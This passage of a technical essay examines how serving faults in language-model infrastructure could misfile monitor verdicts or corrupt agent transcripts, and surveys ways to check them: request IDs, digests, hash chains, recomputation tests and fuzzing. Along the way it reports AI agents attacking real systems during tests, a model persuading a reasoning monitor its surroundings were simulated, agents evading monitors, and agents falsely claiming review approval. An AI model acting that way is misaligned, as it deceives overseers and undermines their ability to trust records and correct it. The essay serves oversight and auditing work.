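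A reviewing model also runs on a serving system, so its verdicts, like an agent's answers, can be delivered to the wrong request. Suppose a monitor rates test runs one after another over a connection that has fallen one response behind. Run 5 contains a break-in, and the monitor correctly rates it "dangerous". The system files that verdict under run 6 and gives run 5 the "safe" that belonged to run 4. The total number of alarms is still correct. Someone opens run 6, finds nothing wrong and dismisses the alarm as the monitor's mistake. A misplaced "safe" is harder to notice than a misplaced answer, such as one about Colombian sport in a coding session, because it looks the same as any other "safe".

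Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Frequent misfiled verdicts would presumably make reviewers more likely to dismiss sound warnings.

Faults in caching and batching can also affect monitors. A monitor reads the same long instructions before every transcript, so if the server matched those instructions to the wrong cached block, the error could distort every verdict until the block left the cache. Rounding differences from batching are a smaller concern, but they could move a borderline score across the alarm threshold. If the agent and its monitor share servers, a fault that degrades the agent's work may also degrade the supervision at the same time.

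These are inferences from how the systems work. The monitoring failures that Anthropic has documented have simpler causes. The July review used an "agentic search", in which a model chooses where to look, and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Later tests showed that a new type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument, made throughout, that its surroundings were simulated.

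The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that its verdicts were recorded against the right transcripts. But they involved only seven runs, so an error that affected one verdict in a thousand would almost certainly not have affected any of them.

### How many records would be wrong

A hypothetical calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that each of 141,000 transcripts contained 50 responses, and that the connections misdelivered responses at the rate GitHub reported for Copilot, 0.00092%. The expected number of foreign responses would be

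141,000 × 50 × 0.0000092 ≈ 65.

There is no evidence of misdelivery in Anthropic's tests. Copilot's rate came from one fault in one company's proxies, and the figure of 50 responses is arbitrary.

At this rate, the chance that a given transcript contains a foreign response is about one in 2,200. The chance that at least one of the six transcripts with break-ins contains one is about one in 360. If one did, the foreign response would replace only one of 50, and the other 49 would normally still show what the agent did. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so they probably contained many more than 50 responses. Longer runs are more likely to include some foreign text, but they also contain more genuine evidence. Scattered misdelivery is therefore very unlikely to hide any one incident.

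False alarms are a greater concern, because there would be about 11 foreign responses for every transcript with a break-in. Anthropic ran these tests on infrastructure without access to customer data, so a foreign response would most likely have come from another test. It might contain commands aimed at that test's target, which in the wrong transcript would look like an attack on something outside the agent's task. If the reviewing model flagged one in ten foreign responses, it would raise six or seven false alarms, about as many as there were real cases.

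Misdelivery at the same rate would hardly matter in a search for something common. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading their monitors in around 2% of them, and of agents misrepresenting their success in another 2% or so. Some agents had falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, and a misdelivered approval could produce a similar transcript. But if each session had 50 responses, Copilot's rate would give about four misdelivered responses in the whole collection, too few to explain some 170 severe cases of each behaviour.

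The calculation also assumes that misdelivered responses are scattered evenly, but a desynchronised connection produces them in a row. If one connection carried a whole run, the same 65 responses could be concentrated in one or two transcripts:

| | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts affected | About 65 | 1 or 2 |
| Foreign responses in an affected transcript | Usually 1 of 50 | Up to all 50 |
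| Chance that a given transcript is affected | 1 in 2,200 | About 1 in 109,000 |

Both columns have the same average rate, but in the clustered case an affected transcript may contain nothing the model wrote for that run, so reading it more carefully would not help.

Clustered faults are most dangerous when they correlate with some feature of the runs. Sticky routing at Anthropic in 2025 kept sending the same conversations to the wrong servers, and the Claude Code fault of 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A fault that affected only runs longer than ten hours might affect a tiny share of 141,000 transcripts but nearly all of those that contain a break-in. An overseer who knew only the average fault rate would have no warning of this.

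### Whether this has ever misled an overseer

No public case shows a serving fault leading an overseer to a false conclusion about what an AI agent did. The faults are well documented, and several would clearly have produced false or incomplete records. The last step, from a false record to a failed investigation, is still an inference.

Two cases come close to a serving fault producing a false monitoring record. GitHub couldn't identify who had received misdelivered Copilot responses because it lacked the records, but it didn't reach a false answer. In the other case, a fault in Claude Code, the program around the model, deleted the model's reasoning, and many users mistook the effects for a decline in the model itself. The results of Stella Laurenzo's audit of stored sessions may partly reflect the same fault, but Anthropic made other changes in those weeks, so it is impossible to say how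 much.

People can also draw wrong conclusions from accurate records. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, after a closer reading of the transcripts and further experiments, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements. It did not suggest that the transcripts were false. The oversight errors documented so far have come from unread or misread transcripts.

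The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has occurred. An investigator misled by a false record would publish what looked like an ordinary finding about the agent, and neither they nor their readers would have reason to suspect the serving system. Checking the finding later would require data that services often delete.

### Privacy against diagnosis

AI companies delete customers' text for good reasons, and many customers insist on it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company will not keep their prompts or responses after processing a request. Automated monitoring is still possible under this promise, but OpenAI's existing safety checks for these customers assess each interaction separately, so they can't detect a danger that appears only across several requests.

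*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day data retention with Claude Fable 5. Many customers, especially in regulated industries such as banking, found this difficult to accept.

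Both companies have since moved towards storage that the customer controls. With Anthropic's new safeguards, customers can keep the records in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic, and warnings go directly to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's developer documentation requires customers who combine it with zero retention to provide the storage.

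Thirty days may be enough to detect misuse in progress, but the incidents described above took longer to discover. Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days. The earliest of the July incidents dated from April, and the fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August. These were test records, so limits on customer data did not apply. Under a 30-day limit, the transcript with the police tip would have been deleted by 17 August, six weeks before anyone found it. Copilot's misrouting ran for six weeks before users' complaints exposed it, so 30 days of stored responses would not have covered the first two weeks.

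Customer-controlled storage can remove the time limit if the customer keeps records for longer, but it splits the evidence between customers. Suppose a fault sends an answer meant for Ana to Ben, who works at another company. Ana's company has a record of her question but no answer. The answer is stored by Ben's company, encrypted with keys that neither Ana's company nor the provider controls. To trace it, the provider would have to ask Ben's company to search for a text that the provider can't describe. If the answer had set off a warning, the warning would have gone to Ben's security team, who might then have investigated Ben.

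These arrangements therefore work better for finding misuse than for diagnosing serving faults. Signs of misuse are mostly in the text, which the customer keeps. To diagnose a serving fault, an investigator has to compare that text with the provider's records of routing, batches and cached state, and the cached state itself is usually gone within a day.

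## Checks that tie a record to what the model did

Two companies can compare their records of an exchange without showing each other any text if both keep a label for the exchange and a short fingerprint of its text. These checks take little computation and catch misdelivery. Checking whether the model computed its answer from the right prompt takes more work, because somebody has to repeat part of the computation.

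### An identifier that makes the round trip

If the client generates a request ID and the engine copies it into the response, the client can reject any response with a different ID. This check requires only a few dozen extra bytes and one comparison. On a desynchronised connection, the client can catch the first misplaced answer before an agent acts on it, because the ID arrives in the headers, ahead of the text.

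Common practice falls short of this. OpenAI generates an ID for each request, returns it with the response and advises customers to log it. The customer first sees this ID when the response arrives, so the ID alone can't reveal a swap. Customers can also supply their own ID in a separate header, which gives both companies the same label to search for. vLLM's ID headers are off by default. Its *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, an older documentation page, warned that they could slow down a busy server significantly. A later list of vLLM's settings from Red Hat has the same default but not the warning.

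These IDs have no formal specification. According to http.dev's *X-Request-ID*, any string is valid as long as the system generating it makes it unique. Long random IDs avoid the clashes that occurred in the faulty MCP library, whose clients all counted from zero.

An ID also has to be traceable to a person. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) describes a common design fault in which an application has its user's identity but calls the model without passing on a user identifier. The provider's records then identify only the application. Even a correct ID doesn't guarantee that the text beside it came from the right prompt, because an engine can put that ID on an answer it computed from another prompt's cached state.

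### Checking who may use a block

After March 2023, OpenAI began to check that data from its Redis cache belonged to the user who had requested it. This is harder to do for a KV cache, because its blocks aren't labelled with a user's name and several users may legitimately share one. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a small extra record for each block, which lists the requests that may read or write the block and the positions the server has filled since it last assigned the block. The KVGuard tool checks this record at five points, from when the server assigns a block to when the GPU reads or writes an entry.

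In a past vLLM fault, two requests shared a block that held the state for "It is". The scheduler moved the second request's writing position back two places, into the shared block, so the state for its next word, "job", overwrote the state for "is". The first request and any later one that reused the block then read "job" instead of "is". Ordinary memory checkers would not detect this, because the write went to a valid address in memory the server had allocated. KVGuard detects it because the second request had permission only to read that block.

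Cheong and colleagues collected 29 such bugs from past fixes, 7 in vLLM and 22 in SGLang, and KVGuard detected all of them. It also found eight new problems and raised no false alarms in their tests. Faults in cached state are therefore more common than the few disputed reports about vLLM would suggest, although many of the 29 appeared only with particular combinations of features.

KVGuard can also test the disputed claim that ordinary models read a previous user's data from recycled blocks, since that would mean reading a position the server had not yet refilled. None of the three new problems in vLLM involved such a read. One of the seven older ones did, but it occurred when the server restored blocks from ordinary memory. This is only modest evidence against the claim, because KVGuard can detect only faults that occur in the workloads it is run on.

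With a 14-billion-parameter model, KVGuard slowed generation by 3.0% in vLLM and 7.4% in SGLang. Its records took up at most 0.11% as much memory as the KV cache. Cheong and colleagues nevertheless intend it for development and testing, not for constant use on live traffic. KVGuard would probably miss a hash collision, or an identifier that left out an image, because in both cases the server would have authorized the request to read the wrong block. Erasing blocks before reuse and separating tenants' caches can prevent some leaks, but neither reports that a mistake has occurred.

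### Two logs of the same response

A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from a text. Even a small change to the text changes the digest, and nobody can recover the text from the digest except by guessing the text and checking whether its digest matches.

Suppose Ana and Ben work for different companies that use the same provider. The engine answers Ana's request, a1, with a command to delete old test data, and Ben's request, b2, with a note that his tests have passed. It logs a digest of each answer. A proxy then delivers Ana's answer to Ben, and Ana's request times out. Each client logs a digest of whatever it received (shortened here to four characters):

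| Request | Digest in the engine's log | Digest in the client's log |
|---|---|---|
| a1, from Ana | 7c1e | None |
| b2, from Ben | e04b | 7c1e |

The two digests for b2 differ, so Ben did not receive what the engine wrote for him. Searching the engine's log for 7c1e leads to a1, which shows that the response was Ana's. The provider can now tell Ana's company where its answer went, and warn Ben's company that its agent may have acted on a command meant for another customer, without anyone disclosing any text. With digests on both sides, GitHub could have identified who received the misdelivered Copilot responses without storing the responses. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so a billion of them take up 32 GB.

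The comparison works only if both sides hash exactly the same text. If a server trims a stop phrase or a gateway reformats the answer after the engine has computed its digest, the response will look misdelivered. A client that disconnects halfway has only part of the text to hash. Digests are also less useful for very short answers, such as a monitor's verdict of "safe", which always has the same digest. Comparing digests would reveal a "safe" where the engine had written "dangerous", but it could not show which of a thousand safe runs a verdict belonged to. Because the digest never changes, it would not keep the verdict secret either.

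Digests of prompts could reveal that the model received something different from what the client sent, as when Anthropic's service removed Claude's earlier reasoning. But providers also change prompts on purpose, for example by adding a hidden system message, so a mismatch alone would not prove a fault. Matching output digests would show only that the client received what the engine produced. They would match even if the engine had used the wrong cached block.

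*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller version of this comparison on coding agents. Normally the agent's harness writes the only record. The researchers audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They placed a second logger outside the harness to record all messages to and from the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. Scripts then compared the two logs. An entry found only in the outside log meant the harness had left something out, and an entry found only in the harness's record meant it had added or changed something.

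In 84 runs for which Dai and colleagues had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and wrongly flagged none of the clean records. In an earlier set of runs, the rules had flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves. AI reviewers that read only the harness's record did much worse. One noticed 49% of the alterations, and another noticed 85% but also called 42% of the clean records altered.

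The comparison also exposed a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used research agent. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left tool calls out of the saved record in 19 of 28 runs. The outside log was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, although a log 1.08 times their size would have been enough.

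This second logger was on the customer's side of the network, so if the provider had misdelivered a response, both logs would have recorded the same wrong response. In one test, Dai and colleagues also retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their log exactly. That sample is too small to rule out a rare fault, since at the rate GitHub reported for Copilot, 708 calls would contain about 0.007 misdelivered responses. The team also looked up each copy by the ID of the completed response. A misdelivered response carries the ID of the request it really belongs to, so its text would match the provider's copy, and only a comparison of the prompts would reveal the swap.

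*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that an independent record is necessary. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and the only evidence is the agent's own log. Whatever that log contains, it would be the same if the agent had sent one more email without approval and not recorded it, so the log cannot establish the claim. A single email in the mail server's log with no matching approval is enough to disprove the claim, as long as the approval log is complete. If part of the approval log is missing, the paper's verdict is "undecidable", because a missing record does not prove that nobody approved the email.

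### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Many systems protect their logs with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation service for agents, calculates

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1), *i*, contents of entry *i*).

If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one that entry 41 depends on. A program that recomputes the chain can detect this mismatch or a missing entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the operator has to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't change it. A digital signature shows whose key signed an entry.

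*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping and notes that Certificate Transparency now uses a related structure across the internet. The method also adds little overhead. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for an agent log, has a target of less than a millisecond per event. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover digests of the text instead of the text, so an operator can delete old text to protect privacy and still verify the chain.

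A hash chain shows that a record has not changed since the system wrote it, but not that the record was accurate when written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and then made aider falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

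An honest mistake would also pass, because Ben's client would seal Ana's answer under his request, making the false entry as hard to change as the true ones. A valid chain also doesn't show that the log is complete, and *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail server recorded four.

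### Recomputing the answer

A verifier can test whether the stated model and prompt produced an answer by running the prompt and answer through the model again. This is quicker than generating the answer, because the verifier already has every token and can process them all in one prefill pass. The verifier can realistically require exact agreement only if its server and the original one use batch-invariant computation on matching hardware and software. Otherwise, as *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, an exact replay also needs the state of the cache, the order of requests and the other requests in the batch. Services rarely keep all of this, so researchers have developed statistics that tolerate small differences.

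*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks an answer using the numbers in the model's last hidden layer, from which the model calculates the next token's scores. Every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest of these numbers, because rounding affects large values least. The verifier recalculates them and compares their exponents, which give each number's scale, and their mantissas, which hold its digits. An answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ by more than a small amount on average.

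In tests of TOPLOC, unaltered runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 exponents, while runs with an altered system prompt differed in at least 67. TOPLOC produced no false positives or false negatives in these tests. But it checks only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model chose the tokens. A provider could pass the check by generating an answer with a cheaper model and running it once through the advertised one.

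Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the choice as well. Many servers pick a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. A verifier who knows the random seed can reproduce the noise. If candidate *i* has score *s*(*i*) and noise *g*(*i*), its total at temperature *T* is

*z*(*i*) = *s*(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*),

and the statistic, called Token-DiFR, is

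δ = *z*(verifier's choice) − *z*(recorded token).

The two choices agree for more than 98% of tokens, and δ is then zero. If rounding has reversed a near tie, such as 5.02 against 5.01, δ is 0.01. If the recorded token had a total of only 1, δ is about 4, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest runs.

Token-DiFR distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with false alarms limited to 1%. Detecting a KV cache compressed to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values. It detected the 4-bit model from two tokens and doesn't need the seed, but like TOPLOC it can't check how the server chose the tokens.

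Karvonen and colleagues cite the Anthropic fault that dropped the most likely token, and simulate a milder sampling bug. Once in every 100 tokens, the server picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32 candidates, regardless of their scores. Token-DiFR detected both versions with Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen3-30B on mixed hardware, the simple average did not reveal the top-2 version, but statistics that gave more weight to rare, large errors worked well.

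A provider that wanted to check all its traffic would face another difficulty. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied separately to 10,000 honest responses, would raise about 100 false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one token that differed from the replay. They therefore combine evidence across responses. For each response, they ask whether it contains a mismatch at a point where the verifier's two highest totals are at least a set distance apart, and calculate

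new evidence = old evidence × [1 + λ(*A* − *q*)],

where *A* is 1 if it does and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often this happens in honest responses, and λ is a weight based on earlier responses. They average the evidence over seven thresholds and raise an alarm when it reaches 200. If the traffic resembles the honest responses used for calibration, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

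The method detected one kind of deliberate change to a server's tokens after a median of 6 to 14 responses, but missed some subtler changes within 250. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) is meant for compromised servers, but points out that detecting faults needs nearly the same system as detecting malicious activity. The method would not notice an isolated fault, though, because with the 125 responses that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used to estimate *q*, a single response can multiply the evidence by at most about nine, far short of the threshold of 200.

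All these methods need the model's weights, so customers can't use them on closed models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) has the provider produce a mathematical proof that reveals neither the weights nor hidden prompts. Producing one for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. At the default settings, a proof can pass with errors in just under half of the computation, so the method targets providers that cut corners on a large scale and may miss a single wrong block.

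The methods differ in what somebody has to store, and none of their tests included a cache mix-up:

| Method | What to store, besides the prompt and answer | Faults tested |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Different models, altered prompts, lower precision |
| Token-DiFR | Random seed and sampling settings | Compressed models and caches, wrong seed, wrong temperature, simulated sampling bugs |
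| Activation-DiFR | From under 1 byte to 30 bytes per token | Compressed models and caches |
| Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues | Random seed, sampling settings and results from honest runs | Deliberate changes to tokens |

*IMMACULATE* (2026) compares the distances between a model's scores in the two runs. It too tested only substituted and compressed models. Karvonen and colleagues treat the effects of batching as harmless noise. This is reasonable for rounding but would be a mistake if another user's data had entered the calculation.

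TOPLOC would probably detect a wrong cached block, because the block would affect the model much as an altered system prompt does, and TOPLOC caught alterations as short as four tokens. These methods should also expose a misdelivered answer if the verifier takes the prompt from the client's log. A check using the engine's log would miss the error, because that log contains the prompt that produced the answer.

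*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test on real cache faults. Its tool, GRIEF, sends overlapping requests to a test server, replays any suspicious one under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. If the replay gives the original token nearly the same probability as its own choice, GRIEF attributes the difference to rounding. Otherwise it reports a fault. For example, it would dismiss the difference if the replay gave the original token 44% and its own choice 45%, but not if it gave them 0.01% and 90%. *MarginGate* (2026) supports this rule, because it found that changes caused by batching are rare and usually occur when the top tokens are nearly tied.

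GRIEF found seven faults, five in vLLM and two in SGLang, that corrupted state or broke the isolation between requests. Developers confirmed all seven. In one case, a user's answer contained a wrong value copied from another request. So contamination through the cache happens in widely used software, regardless of what is true about recycled memory in vLLM. GRIEF can't show how often it happens on commercial services, and it would miss a contaminated answer whose first changed token was still plausible.

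### Test prompts on live servers

A company can also test its own service by sending it prompts with known answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and compares its average log probability over time. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also aims to detect changes, including compression and new system prompts, at low cost. Both methods are designed to detect changes that affect every request until somebody reverses them.

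Rare faults are much harder to catch. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of requests, independently of each other, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Take the misdelivery rate that GitHub reported for Copilot, 0.00092%, and suppose a company sends 10,000 test prompts a day. The chance of missing the fault on a given day is

(1 − 0.0000092)^10,000 ≈ 0.91.

It would take about 326,000 tests, or 33 days at that pace, to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The Copilot fault lasted about 44 days. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so 1,000 tests would almost certainly have included some affected requests, but a test would have caught the fault only if it showed that the answer was worse than usual.

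Misdelivery is easier to recognise, because if each test asks the model to repeat a new random string, a response meant for someone else will almost certainly not contain that string. At 100 tokens per test and $3 per million tokens, 326,000 tests would cost about $100, so money is not the main obstacle.

The formula also assumes that the fault is as likely to affect a test as any other request. Google's fault occurred only with a particular header, and the Claude Code fault only in a session that had been idle for an hour. Test software that never sent that header would miss the first fault, and software that never paused that long would miss the second, however many prompts it sent. Prompts below a provider's minimum length for caching never use the cache, so they can't reveal faults in it. If the fault comes in bursts on a few connections, thousands of tests on other connections do little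 to improve the chance of detecting it.

Good tests therefore imitate real use. The checks on a repaired cache in *Shared KV Caching for Replicated 27B Inference* (2026) included long prompts, planted values that the model had to retrieve exactly, and conversations that alternated on the same server. When a test fails, finding the cause can be inexpensive. *Ekka* (2026) presents an automated system that diagnosed 17 silent errors in vLLM and SGLang for about $30 each on average.

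Customers' own requests provide a far larger sample for detecting misdelivery than test prompts do. At Copilot's rate, a service with a million requests a day would misdeliver about nine responses daily. Clients could reject all nine by checking a unique ID sent to the engine with each request and returned with the response.
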